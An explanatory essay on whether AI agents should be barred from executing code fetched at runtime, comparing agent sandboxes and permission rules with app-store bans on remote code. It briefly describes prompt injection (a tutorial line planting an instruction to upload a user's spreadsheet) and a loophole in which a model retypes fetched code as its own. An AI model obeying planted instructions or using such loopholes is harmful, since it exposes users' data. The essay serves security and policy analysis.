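# Should AI agents be barred from executing code fetched at runtime?

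## What counts as executing code fetched at runtime?

Fetched code is code that a program downloads while running and then executes, and that was not in the package its user or a reviewer accepted. Browser extension and phone app stores forbid or restrict it. AI agents are language models that work through a task by choosing actions on a computer and seeing the results. They routinely run fetched code when they install software, copy and start other people's projects, or follow directions they find online.

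Whether agents should face a rule like the stores' depends a good deal on what the rule would count as fetched code. An agent doing even a small office task can take in outside material by several routes, some of which look nothing like a browser extension downloading a script.

### Packages, interpreters and store review

A package is a bundle of code that someone publishes under a name and a version number so that other people can install it in one step. Most software projects rely on packages by other authors. A project usually lists the packages it needs in a file called a manifest, and a program called a package manager (pip for Python, npm for JavaScript) downloads them from a public registry.

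An interpreter is a program that reads instructions as data and carries them out. A Python file does nothing until the Python interpreter reads it. Permission to run an interpreter therefore comes close to permission to run anything. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that 5% of active command-line users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had let the agent run any command without asking, and another 43% had written rules that let it run an interpreter. Anthropic regards the two permissions as essentially equivalent in practice.

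In a store review, a platform checks an app, extension or tool before publishing it. Reviewers examine a fixed set of files, so the review is most informative when the software ships with all the logic it will run. Google's *Deal with remote hosted code violations*, a help page for Chrome extension developers, defines "remotely hosted code" as anything the browser executes that comes from outside the extension's own files, and it does not count data. To apply this definition, reviewers must be able to tell code from data, which is fairly easy for a browser extension but much harder for a program that takes instructions in English.

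### How an agent works

People have used the word "agent" for many things. The software developer Simon Willison defines an agent in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025) as a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool here is any function the model can request, such as running a command, opening a file or searching the web.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. A program on the user's computer, called the harness, sends the user's request to the model along with a list of available tools. The model replies with text, which is either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as running `ls`, the command that lists the files in a folder. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model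 gives a final answer, which can take hundreds of tool calls.

The model only produces text, which other software turns into action. Any technical barrier to fetched code would have to sit in that software, or beneath it in the operating system or the network. Without a barrier, an agent can run a wide range of code. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, Claude Code can use any command its user could run, including package managers and scripts.

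Tool servers and skills are two common ways for users to extend an agent. A tool server is a program that gives the agent more functions to call, usually over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for such connections. The standard's specification, Model Context Protocol (2026), lets a model discover and call a server's tools automatically, but recommends that a human always be able to refuse a call. A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads for a kind of task. Anthropic's *Getting started with loops* includes an example skill for checking changes to a website's appearance. Claude Code shows the model a short description of each skill at the start and loads the full text only when the model uses it.

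Everything a tool returns goes into the same prompt as the user's request. This allows prompt injection, in which text in a web page, file or tool result makes an agent follow someone other than its user. Anthropic scans for such text in file contents, web pages, command output and replies from external tools, which together make up most of what an agent reads.

The usual way to limit the damage is a sandbox, which restricts the files, networks and credentials that running code can reach. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that Codex also applies its limits to the programs the agent starts, so a package manager runs under the same restrictions as the command that launched it. But Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox applies only to the command-running tool that Codex itself supplies, and that tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits. Unlike a sandbox, an approval prompt gives a person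 the chance to stop code before it runs.

### One chart, five kinds of material and a remote tool

Suppose a shop owner keeps sales figures in a spreadsheet in a project folder. The folder's manifest lists one package, which reads spreadsheet files. The owner asks an agent for a chart of sales by region. The agent finds and reads a web tutorial on charts, which recommends a chart template repository (a shared folder of code). The agent clones the repository, copying it to the owner's disk, and runs its setup script. It installs the package listed in the manifest and a charting package that isn't listed. Then it writes and runs a forty-line script to draw the chart. Some of the sales are in euros, so the agent also calls a currency converter that a company runs on its own server.

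The setup script is the plainest case, because it is downloaded and run directly. Programmers call this `curl | bash`, after a one-line command that downloads a script and executes it. Saving the script to disk first makes little difference. Anthropic took that view in the default rules for Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second model vets the agent's actions before they run. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) reproduces some of those rules, which put running code from a freshly cloned repository in the same category as `curl | bash`. The category also includes some data files. Python's "pickle" format, for example, stores objects in a way that can execute code when a program opens the file, so a chart template saved as a pickle would be fetched code even though it looks like a document.

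The spreadsheet package is a declared dependency, a package already listed in the project's manifest when the agent starts work, so someone other than the agent chose it. Anthropic's rules allowed the agent to install such packages only if it had not edited the manifest during the session, since otherwise it could add any package to the list and then install it as "declared". The listing is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem, because a manifest can name a package without fixing the version. The agent could then install a version released this morning of a package that a programmer approved last year. Willison made this objection on the day the rules appeared, citing an attack that morning through LiteLLM, a package for connecting to language models.

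The agent, rather than a person, chose the charting package. It comes from the same registry and its install command looks almost the same, but Anthropic did not extend the allowance for declared dependencies to packages chosen this way. It cited the risk of typosquatting, in which an attacker publishes a harmful package under a name very close to a popular one.

The forty-line script, which the model wrote on the spot, meets the definition whenever the model runs on a remote server, as it normally does with Codex. The harness sends a prompt over the internet, and the reply contains the command to execute. The script was also not part of any package that someone had reviewed. Few people would call it fetched, though, because it has no outside author. It differs from other fetched code because it comes from a model the owner has already chosen to rely on, but the difference is a matter of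 degree, since the model may have copied half the script from the tutorial.

The tutorial belongs with written instructions fetched from elsewhere, as does a skill that an agent downloads in the middle of a task. The model reads this text and acts on it. No interpreter runs it in the ordinary sense, but the result can be the same as if a program had run. Here, the agent cloned the repository because a web page recommended it. That advice served the owner, but if the page's author had planted a line telling the agent to upload the spreadsheet somewhere, the same mechanism would have been prompt injection.

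The currency converter is different from these because its code never runs on the owner's machine. Google Cloud's *MCP server overview* distinguishes local tool servers, which typically run on the user's computer, from remote ones, which run on the service's infrastructure and exchange messages with the agent. Calling a remote tool executes code that the owner cannot inspect and the operator can change at any time. But that code cannot access the owner's files. It receives what the agent sends, and it can affect the owner's machine only through its reply, which enters the prompt like any other text. A local tool server that the agent downloads and starts is not exempt in this way. It belongs with the setup script or the charting package, depending on how it arrived.

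### Three readings of a ban

A ban could cover some or all of this list. A narrow ban would forbid only code that the agent downloads and runs directly. A middle version would also forbid packages the agent picks itself, which is close to where Anthropic drew the line in March 2026. A broad ban would apply the stores' principle in full, so all the logic an agent runs or obeys would have to be in the package that someone accepted beforehand.

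| Step in the charting task | What it involves | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the cloned repository's setup script | Code run directly | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Install the charting package | Package the agent picked | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Install the spreadsheet package | Declared dependency | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden unless already installed |
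| Follow the tutorial's directions | Fetched instructions | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Run the forty-line script | Code the model wrote | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden unless exempted |
| Call the currency converter | Remote tool | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, but not obeying directions in its reply |

An obvious weakness of the narrow reading is that installing a package also downloads code, which runs as soon as a script uses it. The difference is that the package comes from a registry with names and version numbers rather than from an arbitrary web address, and an attacker can publish to a registry too. The middle reading partly addresses this by requiring that a person name the package, or at least that it be listed in a file older than the session.

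The forty-line script is a problem for the broad reading. If code the model writes counts as fetched, the agent can run almost nothing, because it writes nearly every command as it goes. Defenders of the broad reading must either exempt model-written code or accept an agent limited to functions its makers shipped in advance. The exemption also creates a loophole, because a model can retype code it has just read and run it as its own.

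### Confining or signing: the choice in the 1990s

Web browsers have run fetched code since the 1990s. A page can carry a small program that starts on the visitor's computer when the page opens, and security researchers called this mobile code. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) collects official definitions of the term. The main definition in its *mobile code* entry covers software that comes from a remote system and runs locally "without explicit installation or execution by the recipient". That last condition is hard to apply to agents. The shop owner never installed the charting package, but the agent installed it on the owner's behalf with an explicit command. It is unclear whether that counts as the recipient's own act, and there was no reason to consider the question when the definition was written.

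One of two competing early approaches to mobile code was to confine it, as Sun's Java language did. A Java applet, a small program inside a web page, ran in a sandbox, and NIST's *Sandbox* entry still gives the applet as its widely used example. In 1997 Wallach, Balfanz and colleagues described the restrictions in *Extensible Security Architectures for Java*. Java fully trusted code from the local disk and did not trust code from the network at all. An applet could not open any files, and it could connect only to the machine it came from. These limits kept applets from stealing or destroying files, but they also made it impossible to write a word processor as an applet.

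Microsoft's ActiveX relied on signatures instead. A developer digitally signed a program, and the browser checked who had signed it and whether anyone had altered it since. In *How Does Java Security Stack Up?*, from *Securing Java* (1999), Gary McGraw and Edward Felten stressed that these checks did not show whether the program was malicious, and that once the user accepted it, it could do anything on the machine. About a year after ActiveX arrived, Tech Monitor wrote that signing was supposed to limit the behaviour of the developer, whereas Java limited the behaviour of the code.

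Tools around agents still use both ideas. The Codex sandbox confines code much as the applet sandbox did. Pinning means accepting only one exact version of a package, usually identified by a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint computed from the file). It keeps the part of signing that detects alteration. A ban like the stores' is a third approach, under which the program does not run outside code at all.

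### Who would forbid what, and where

The meaning of "barred" depends on who imposes the restriction and who can lift it. The agent's vendor can set a default, an employer can impose a rule on its staff's agents, users can restrict their own, and a marketplace or government could require a ban. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's block on `curl | bash` is a "soft" rule, so the agent may go ahead if the user directly and specifically asks for that exact action. An administrator can instead set a deny rule that no user can override, but such rules match particular tools and commands, and "fetched code" is hard to express as a pattern. A restriction that users can lift by asking protects people from what the agent does unasked, but not from harmful actions that users request because they are following instructions on a web page.

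The environment matters at least as much. On the owner's laptop, without a sandbox, the setup script could read whatever the owner can read, including saved passwords. In the cloud version of Codex, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, a setup phase with network access installs the dependencies the user has specified. The system then removes any secrets it needed for setup, and the agent starts work in an isolated container that is offline by default. Under those defaults, the spreadsheet package is installed before the agent starts, and the charting package can't be installed unless the owner listed it in advance. The result is close to the middle reading, even without a rule about code, because the agent has no network connection to fetch any.

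With these terms defined, the question is whether vendors, employers or governments should stop agents from executing fetched code, in the narrow, middle or broad sense, on machines where that code could reach something the user needs to protect. A further question is whether the user should be able to lift the restriction.

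## What exactly do extension and app stores forbid?

The Chrome Web Store, Apple's App Store and Google Play all restrict code that arrives after review, but they apply different tests. Chrome Web Store reviewers must be able to work out everything an extension does from the files the developer submitted. Apple's test is mostly whether downloaded code changes what an app does. Google Play's test depends on what kind of file an app downloads and where the file comes from. The same script can pass one test and fail another, so "a rule like the stores'" could mean several different rules for agents.

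### Chrome: what a reviewer can see

Chrome's rule covers extensions built on Manifest V3, the current version of its extension format. According to Google, extensions could previously load scripts from any web address. Google's *Additional Requirements for Manifest V3* now requires that an extension's full functionality be "easily discernible from its submitted code". The extension may load data from elsewhere, but the data must not contain logic.

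Suppose a developer offers a coupon finder, an extension that tries discount codes at online checkouts. Retailers keep redesigning their checkouts, so the developer wants to update the extension every day without waiting for review. The developer might try to do this through any of the three common violations Google lists.

The most direct way for an extension to run remote code is for one of its pages to include a `<script>` tag that points to a file on the developer's server. The browser downloads and runs the file whenever the page opens. The extension could also download the file as text and pass it to `eval()`, a JavaScript function that runs a string as code. Google forbids both, along with any other way of running a string from a remote source as code.

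The third violation is building an interpreter to run "complex commands fetched from a remote source", even if the commands arrive as data. Here the coupon finder would ship with a small program that runs commands the developer invented, such as "open the cart" or "if the total is over 50, try SAVE10". The server would send lists of these commands in JSON, a text format for data. It would send no JavaScript, but the developer could still make the extension do new things by sending a new list. Without this clause, developers could use such an interpreter to get around the first two bans.

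The policy does not define "complex". A file listing this week's discount codes is clearly data, and a file full of conditions and loops is effectively a program. A file that gives the label of the discount code box on each retailer's site is harder to classify, because it contains no commands but changes what the extension does on those sites. Google partly clarifies the rule by permitting a remote configuration file that determines which features are on, or that runs an A/B test (showing different versions of a feature to different users), as long as all the logic for those features is in the package. So a reviewer can ask whether the file selects among behaviours already in the package or describes new ones.

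Google applies the rule regardless of who wrote the code. It made no exception for developers who broke the rule by using Firebase Auth, Google's own library for signing users in, which included remote code. The rule also covers code that never runs, so a developer has to remove an unused function if it would load a remote script. Reviewers evaluate the compiled version of the extension, which may contain remote calls from libraries the developer has never looked at closely.

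Developers can still use as much outside code as they like if they download it before submission. Google's guide includes a short build script that finds imports from web addresses, downloads the files and writes them into the package. Its example is Moment, a date library hosted on a public server. An extension can ship with a copy of Moment but can't load the identical code from that server while running.

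Chrome lets extensions run remote logic through two APIs (sets of functions that software makes available to other programs). The User Scripts API serves extensions such as Tampermonkey, which run small scripts that users supply themselves and so can't include those scripts when they ship. Users must turn on Chrome's developer mode before any script runs, and Google may remove an extension that uses the API for other purposes. The Debugger API lets an extension use the same protocol as Chrome's own developer tools. During use, Chrome displays a warning bar at the top of the window, and closing the bar ends the session. The exemption covers only code that goes through the API, so the coupon finder could not use the Debugger API for one feature and then load remote scripts for another.

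Google also exempts code that runs without access to the extension's special permissions. An extension may have permissions that an ordinary web page lacks, such as access to the addresses of the user's open tabs. An iframe (a web page embedded in another page) or a sandboxed page cannot call the functions that use these permissions, so Google lets it load remote code. Google treats these pages much like servers that the extension communicates with. Reviewers must still be able to tell what the extension does, and the rules on user data still apply. As with Java applets in the 1990s, limiting what the code can access replaces some of the need for review.

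An extension can also hand work to a server. The coupon finder could send the contents of a shopping cart to its developer's server and get back the best discount code, however complicated the calculation. The code for that calculation never runs in the browser. The main risk is then the data the extension sends, as with the currency converter in the charting task.

The policy's last clause is probably its most powerful. It lets Google reject an extension or remove it from the store if reviewers cannot determine its full functionality, even if they haven't found a remote script. Google's *Troubleshooting Chrome Web Store violations* describes the policy's intent more narrowly, as keeping remotely hosted code out of extensions, but the clause would also cover an extension with no remote code if reviewers could not understand its files.

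### Apple: what the code changes

Apple regulates fetched code in two documents, the *App Review Guidelines* that its reviewers apply and the licence agreement that developers accept. Guideline 2.5.2 requires apps to be "self-contained in their bundles", meaning the packages that developers submit. An app may not fetch and run code that adds or changes features. Apple also applies this guideline to iPhone apps distributed outside the App Store in the European Union and Japan.

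Apple had added the condition about features by June 2018. According to a side-by-side comparison by iClarified, an Apple news site, the earlier wording barred apps from downloading, installing or executing code, whether or not it affected features. Read literally, the new wording permits downloaded code that leaves an app's features unchanged, such as a bug fix. But the boundary is not obvious. If a retailer redesigns its site and the coupon finder stops working there, a script that gets the finder working again could count as a bug fix or as a change in functionality.

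The licence agreement draws a different distinction. Apple forbids apps to download or install "executable code", which in this context seems to mean programs already compiled for the device. Interpreted code, such as JavaScript, is allowed on three conditions:

- It must not change the app's primary purpose by adding features inconsistent with what the developer intended and advertised.
- It must not bypass code signing, the sandbox or other security features of the operating system.
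- In an App Store app, it must not create a store for other apps.

Apple revised both documents in October 2026, but its lists of changes mention neither guideline 2.5.2 nor this section of the licence.

The guideline and the licence are not fully consistent. Suppose the iPhone version of the coupon finder downloads a script that adds price-drop alerts. Alerts suit a shopping app, so the script appears to meet the licence's first condition. But it introduces a feature, which the guideline forbids. A cautious developer would follow the guideline, which is stricter, and submit the alerts as an app update.

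Some of this vagueness is deliberate. Phillip Shoemaker, a former head of App Review who wrote the guidelines, says he kept them vague to give reviewers room to judge new kinds of apps without giving bad actors precise rules to argue from (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts*). Vague rules may work for human reviewers, but software that enforces a rule automatically would need a more exact one.

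Both documents make an exception for learning to program. Under the guideline, educational apps may download code "in limited circumstances" if the code serves no other purpose and the user can view and edit all of the source. Apple's licence also limits the downloaded program to 80% of the screen, requires the app to make clear that the user is in a programming environment, and bars precompiled libraries from the download. The screen limit presumably stops a downloaded program from passing as a separate app. Because the exception is written for learners, it offers little to professional tools. Apple's dispute with AI coding apps has centred on guideline 2.5.2.

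Apple also allows some programs by classing them as content. Under guideline 1.2.1, an app may let its users create and share "experiences", including casual games, if these do not change the app's core features. Although a casual game is software, Apple treats it as user-generated content, like a video or an article, which the app must moderate. Apple's classification depends on the program's role in the app as well as its technical form.

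The Mac App Store has a stricter rule, guideline 2.4.5, which forbids apps from downloading other apps, additional code or "resources" to add functionality or significantly change the app from what reviewers saw. Since "resources" could include a data file, a developer could break this rule without sending any code. The licence also bars these apps from containing a plug-in store, and gives the example of an audio app with a shop for audio filters. But it lets developers distribute Mac apps outside the App Store, so a Mac owner who wants software that downloads plug-ins can get it elsewhere.

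### Features that appear after approval

The coupon finder's developer could also change what the app does after review without sending any code. The app could ship with a second set of features switched off, and the developer's server could turn them on a week after approval. Guideline 2.5.2 fits this case poorly because the app doesn't download any code.

Apple has a separate rule on hidden features. Until October 2026 it was in guideline 2.3.1, which barred "hidden, dormant, or undocumented features" and required developers to describe every new feature specifically in their notes to reviewers. On 16 October Apple published a new guideline, 2.5.19, to cover hidden features instead. Apple's *Latest News* presents it as a clarification of a longstanding ban on misrepresenting an app during review and then changing it after approval, for example by adding functionality that the submitted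 version lacked. Developers who do this risk losing the app and their membership of Apple's developer programme.

Rijo (2026), in *Apple's App Store rules now require apps to remove AI intimate imagery*, pointed out that Apple's published rules do not exactly match its own summary of them. The Japanese phone news site すまほん!!'s *審査後に「変身」する悪質アプリ、ついにアップルが強硬策* (2026) paraphrases the text of guideline 2.5.19. By its account, apps must not include hidden, dormant or undocumented features, and their functionality must be clear to users and reviewers. Developers who try to hide undocumented features in the app's compiled code, for instance by deliberately making the code hard to read, can lose the app or their account.

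The difference could matter for an app whose new features are on a server. Apple's summary is about change over time, so it would cover a new feature wherever it came from. The guideline, as the Japanese site paraphrases it, is mainly about what an app includes, which might be only a web view (a browser window embedded in an app) and an address to open in it. Apple could still reasonably call whatever appears there later an undocumented feature, but this takes some interpretation.

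Apple's example is "nudification" apps, which make sexually explicit images of real people without their consent. A WIRED investigation that Tsai quotes found a network of more than 400 connected domains and apps, many posing as everyday services such as language tuition. After each download, the app sent the server information such as the user's language and where they had come from. The server's reply determined whether the app showed its harmless version or loaded the explicit one as a web interface. Tsai argues that app review cannot defend against this tactic and that Apple can only punish it afterwards.

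Google explicitly allows a Chrome extension to use a remote file to decide which features are enabled, because the code for those features is in the package and reviewers can read it. The developer would still have to disclose the features, since an extension that does things its listing doesn't mention breaks Google's rule against deceptive behaviour. Apple's licence is stricter. Without Apple's written approval, an app may not unlock additional features except through Apple's own distribution and in-app purchase systems. Read literally, this would restrict many ordinary feature switches.

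### Google Play: the kind of file and its source

Google's *Device and Network Abuse* policy prohibits Android apps distributed through Google Play from updating themselves by any method other than Google Play's own. They also may not download executable code from anywhere else, such as dex files (compiled Android code), JAR files (packaged Java programs) and .so files (libraries compiled for the device's processor).

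This rule depends on where the code comes from, regardless of what it does. If the coupon finder downloads a .so file from its developer's server to fix a crash, it breaks the rule, even if none of its features change. If Google Play delivers the same file, the rule does not apply. For an agent, the nearest equivalent would be a rule that it may install anything from one approved registry and nothing from elsewhere.

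Google exempts code that runs in a virtual machine (a simulated computer) or an interpreter, if this gives the code only "indirect access to Android APIs", the functions through which apps use the phone. The policy's example is JavaScript in a web view or browser. A compiled library can call these functions directly, but a script in a web view can reach them only through what the browser provides. The exemption therefore depends on the code being confined, much as Chrome's exemption for isolated pages does.

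"Indirect" is a weak limit on its own, because a developer could write an interpreter that passes along every request a script makes. Google therefore has a second rule that apps, and third-party code built into them, must not allow "potential" violations of any Google Play policy if they load interpreted code such as JavaScript, Python or Lua at runtime. The word "potential" seems to make developers responsible for everything a downloaded script could do, even if it has never done it.

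The policy also limits what an app may let a web page do. A developer can add a JavaScript interface to a web view, which lets scripts on the page call functions in the app. Google lists using such an interface with untrusted web content as a violation, for example when the page loads over an unencrypted `http://` connection and someone else on the network could alter it. The exemption for web views is therefore safest for developers who let the page do only what it could do in an ordinary browser.

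Google Play even allows apps that simulate all or part of an Android system and run other apps inside it. These container apps must check each app for a flag that opts it out of running in such an environment, and must not load any app that has one. The developer of the loaded app therefore decides whether to opt out, whereas Chrome's exemption for user scripts depends on the user.

### The rules side by side

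| Store | What it forbids | What it exempts or permits | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome Web Store | Scripts from outside the package, execution of fetched text, interpreters for complex fetched commands | User Scripts and Debugger APIs, isolated pages, remote settings for logic already in the package | Whether reviewers can determine the full functionality |
| App Store for iPhone | Downloaded executable code, other downloaded code that introduces or changes features, hidden features | Interpreted code within the app's advertised purpose (if it also satisfies 2.5.2), apps for learning to program | Whether the app's functions change |
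| Mac App Store | Downloaded apps, code or resources that add functionality or significantly change the app | Downloads that do neither | Whether the app differs from what reviewers saw |
| Google Play | dex, JAR and .so files from other sources, self-updates outside Google Play | Interpreted code with indirect access to Android APIs, if it cannot break other policies | The type and origin of the file |

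None of these tests can replace the others. A file's type and origin are the easiest for software to check, but they reveal little about what the code does. Change of function is closer to what users care about, but someone has to decide what counts as a function. Reviewability leaves the least room for surprises, but it also excludes the largest amount of harmless code.

### One script in a web view

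The stores can treat the same file very differently. Suppose each version of the coupon finder displays a web page that loads `checkout.js` from the developer's server. At first the script only sorts coupons by value.

Google Play allows this, since its policy lists JavaScript in a web view as an example of exempt code. The iPhone and Mac versions also appear to comply, because the script is interpreted and adds no features. However, Apple requires apps that browse the web to use its own browser engine, WebKit, unless the developer has permission to use another. The Chrome extension breaks Google's rule if one of its own pages loads the script, even though the script only sorts a list. Google does permit the script to run in an iframe that is isolated from the extension's powers, provided reviewers can still determine everything the extension does.

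A month later the developer adds price-drop alerts to `checkout.js`, keeping the file's name and address the same, and submits nothing for review. On Google Play the verdict stays the same. On the iPhone the script now introduces a feature, so guideline 2.5.2 forbids it, although the licence might not. The Mac version breaks the rule against downloading code that adds functionality. The Chrome iframe is still exempt from the ban on remote code, but the developer will find it harder to argue that reviewers can determine the extension's full functionality, because part of it didn't exist when they reviewed it.

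Suppose the developer edits the script again so that it secretly collects and sells users' shopping histories. Where the file came from now matters much less. Chrome's rules on user data apply both inside and outside the iframe. Apple's licence forbids collecting user data without prior consent, however the code arrived. On Google Play, the developer is responsible if the downloaded script breaks any of the store's other policies. In all three stores, though, reviewers approved the app when the script only sorted coupons.

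## Why do platforms forbid it, and what do critics say?

The coupon finder's reviewers had no way of knowing about the later versions of its script. The main argument for the stores' rules starts from this problem. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A review tells users something about one fixed set of files.
2. A program that runs fetched code can run files outside that set, and its developer can replace them at any time.
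3. So the store's approval does not tell users what the program will do.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that makes its own browser extensions, opposed most of Manifest V3, Google's rules for extensions. But EFF (2019) agreed that nobody can ensure an extension is what it appears to be if it can download new instructions after installation.

However, Chrome enforces an extension's permissions whatever code the extension downloads. A fetched script can't read the user's browsing history unless the extension has permission. Approval therefore still limits the harm from an extension with few permissions. It offers much less protection against the coupon finder, which has to read checkout pages to work and could use the same access to copy card numbers.

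Google says developers did exploit this gap. In December 2020, David Li and Simeon Vincent of the Chrome team wrote on the Chromium Blog that bad actors were using remotely hosted code to get around Google's malware detection. Oliver Dunk, who works with extension developers at Google, gave a similar reason in 2024 when he replied to a developer's complaint, *Serious Issues with MV3 Restrictions* (LXGIC, 2024). He said extensions had abused remote code to "run code that hadn't gone through the Chrome Web Store review process". Neither statement includes a count of the extensions that did this.

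Google also expected the ban to make review easier. Li and Vincent predicted that reviews would become faster and more thorough, so developers could release updates sooner. Pete LePage, introducing Chrome 88, said the ban helps reviewers understand the risks an extension poses. Reviewers can only do this if they can read the code. Google had already banned obfuscated code (code deliberately made hard to read) in October 2018, including any that an extension fetched from the web. Chromium Blog (2018) reported that over 70% of the malicious and rule-breaking extensions Google blocked contained obfuscated code. It is hard to tell how well obfuscation predicted a bad extension without knowing how many harmless extensions also used it.

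Apple's rule seems to have a similar purpose. According to heise's *Apple blocks updates for vibe-coding apps*, it is meant to stop apps that look harmless in the store and then download content that breaks the rules.

### Responsibility, recall and users who can't read code

Self-contained packages make it easier to hold developers responsible. The store has a copy of each version and a record of which account submitted it, so if the coupon finder steals card numbers, investigators can look for the code that did it. A developer who uses a remote script can replace it before anyone looks, or send the harmful version only to some users. Developers can also lose their accounts. Apple terminated about 193,000 developer accounts in 2025, according to Rijo.

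Platforms also forbid code fetched at runtime because they can't recall it. Google can disable an extension that people have already installed, though LXGIC complained about the message users then see, which says the extension contained malicious software. Disabling works best when the harmful code is part of a particular version, because the store can block that version and approve a corrected one. If the code is on the developer's server, the store can remove the extension but not the script, which the developer could load from another extension the next day.

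Both arguments matter more because most users can't judge code themselves and need someone with the skill and time to examine it for them. EFF discussed DataSpii, a 2019 report by the researcher Sam Jadali about extensions that secretly collected people's browsing histories. Sensitive information from more than four million people, including tax returns and medical records, may have been leaked to data brokers. Some of the extensions had between 800,000 and 1.4 million users each, so popularity was a poor guide to safety. EFF agreed that better review was needed to help users make informed choices, but thought users should remain free to install the extensions they want.

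### Harm from code in the package

Critics object that an extension can do a lot of harm without fetching any code. EFF pointed out that Manifest V3 would still let extensions see which addresses users visit and what the pages contain. An extension could ship with all the code it needs to collect this information and send it to a data broker. EFF also described how buyers or hijackers take over honest extensions and publish harmful updates. People had publicly accused HoverZoom, one of the extensions in the DataSpii report, at least six years earlier. EFF therefore thought Google should enforce its existing policies by reviewing all popular extensions and responding promptly to reports of abuse.

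This is a good argument against relying on a ban alone, but it doesn't show that the ban is useless. EFF's remedy was better review, which helps much less if the developer can change the code afterwards. EFF seems to have recognised this. In 2019 it called the ban the only part of Manifest V3 that directly addressed abuses like DataSpii, and EFF (2021) said Google was right to ban remotely hosted code, with some exceptions, such as for user scripts. It objected to Google bundling the ban with unrelated limits on what extensions can do, especially on how they block ads and trackers.

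A developer could also use Google's allowance for remote settings to switch on a harmful feature after review. The ban ensures that the feature's code is in the version submitted for review, but reviewers still have to find it and recognise what it does.

### Fixes that have to wait for a reviewer

If the coupon finder's developer discovers a security hole, a remote script could deliver the fix to every user within minutes. If all the code has to be in the package, users must wait until a reviewer approves the update.

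This delay most affects developers of extensions that work against other people's websites. LXGIC's extension let people load content from certain sites without ads, and those sites kept changing their domain names and other technical details. LXGIC wanted to respond immediately and said store review took too long. Dunk suggested sending the changing parts as rules, which Chrome treats as data, and loading Google's reCAPTCHA test in a sandboxed frame. A week later, LXGIC reported that Google had suspended the extension without a fair chance to explain. The case is weak evidence against the ban itself because Google's notice also objected to obscured code, and Dunk thought a different policy might be responsible.

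EFF made a more general argument about speed. Advertisers change their tracking methods to get around blockers, so blocker developers have to keep changing their methods too. However, EFF used this argument against another part of Manifest V3, which restricts blocking extensions to a limited set of rules that the browser supports.

The usual reply to the objection about delay is that anyone who took over the coupon finder's server could send malicious code to every user as quickly as the developer could send a fix. Whether delay or attack is the greater risk depends on how often developers need urgent fixes, how often attackers take over servers, and how long review takes.

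Review times may be getting harder to control. AI has made it easier to produce apps through "vibe coding", in which people describe software in plain language and a model writes it. *Vibecoded apps are flooding Apple's App Store* (Mehrotra, 2026) reported that submissions had doubled that year. The figure given at Apple's developer conference in June was over 1,000 apps an hour, according to *Apple needs a better solution for the App Store's vibe coding flood* (Burkhardt, 2026). MacRumors' *Apple Quietly Blocks Updates for Popular 'Vibe Coding' Apps* reported that some developers had noticed slower approvals by March. Google's prediction that a ban would speed up review assumed that the number of submissions would stay manageable.

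### Revenue and rival platforms

An app store that bars apps from running other programs also keeps them from becoming rival stores. In March 2024 the US Justice Department, joined by 16 state and district attorneys general, sued Apple for monopolising or attempting to monopolise smartphone markets. Part of the case concerns "super apps", which offer many services in one place and can host small apps called mini programs. MacRumors gives the example of WeChat, which people in China use for messages and payments, but cautions that weaker US demand for super apps may be partly cultural.

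According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DOJ's Monopolization Case Against Apple*, the Justice Department alleges that Apple changed its guidelines to suppress super apps, in particular by making mini programs difficult for users to find. Apple might want to do this, according to the law firm WSGR, because mini programs could let users and developers bypass the App Store, and because people who use a super app on their iPhone could more easily switch to another phone that has it.

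Apple's defenders could reply that a super app full of unreviewed programs poses the very risk that app review is meant to prevent. A rule can protect both users and revenue, so a financial motive doesn't show that the rule fails to protect users. A more useful test is whether a restriction goes further than safety requires. If Apple did make mini programs hard to find, that is difficult to defend on safety grounds, because hiding a program doesn't make its code safer. Requiring the super app's owner to review mini programs would address the risk more directly, although Apple would have to trust that owner's reviewers.

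EFF had related worries about Google, noting in 2021 that over two-thirds of people used Chrome, so extension developers had to follow Google's rules or lose most of their users. It also feared that limits on privacy extensions would favour advertisers. EFF supported the ban on remote code, so its concern was mainly that Google could combine a reasonable security rule with other restrictions and developers would have to accept them all.

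### Apple and the AI coding apps

In 2026 a dispute between Apple and three vibe coding companies, Replit, Vibecode and Anything, tested most of these arguments. The companies' iPhone apps let people describe an app and preview a working version, which was necessarily software that Apple's reviewers had never seen.

Anything's app appeared in the App Store in November 2025, apparently without trouble, but Apple began blocking its updates in December. That month Replit added a way to build and deploy iPhone apps from a phone. Replit updated its app in January and then couldn't publish another update for four months.

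The dispute became public in March, when the news site The Information reported that Apple was blocking updates to Replit and Vibecode. Apple told MacRumors that it had no rule specifically against vibe coding, and pointed to guideline 2.5.2 and the licence's condition about an app's primary purpose.

Apple seems to have objected mainly to in-app previews of generated software. Replit, which showed these previews in a web view, argued that the generated code ran in a separate virtual machine and that the iPhone only displayed the result, much as a social media app displays a page when someone opens a link. According to The Decoder's *Apple reportedly blocks vibe-coding apps from publishing updates*, Apple's reviewers initially rejected this argument. After months of discussion, Apple appeared ready to approve an update if Replit opened the generated apps in an external browser. Reviewers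 told Vibecode they would probably approve its updates if it stopped generating software for Apple devices.

Replit's argument is at least partly right. The apps its users build run in isolated environments on Google Cloud, so their server code resembles the currency converter in the charting task. But a web app usually also includes JavaScript that runs on the user's device, so the iPhone would be running fetched code. Moving the preview to Safari doesn't change that, because the same script runs on the same phone. It does remove one risk, because in Safari the script could not call functions in Replit's app. It also makes it clearer to users that they have left the app Apple reviewed.

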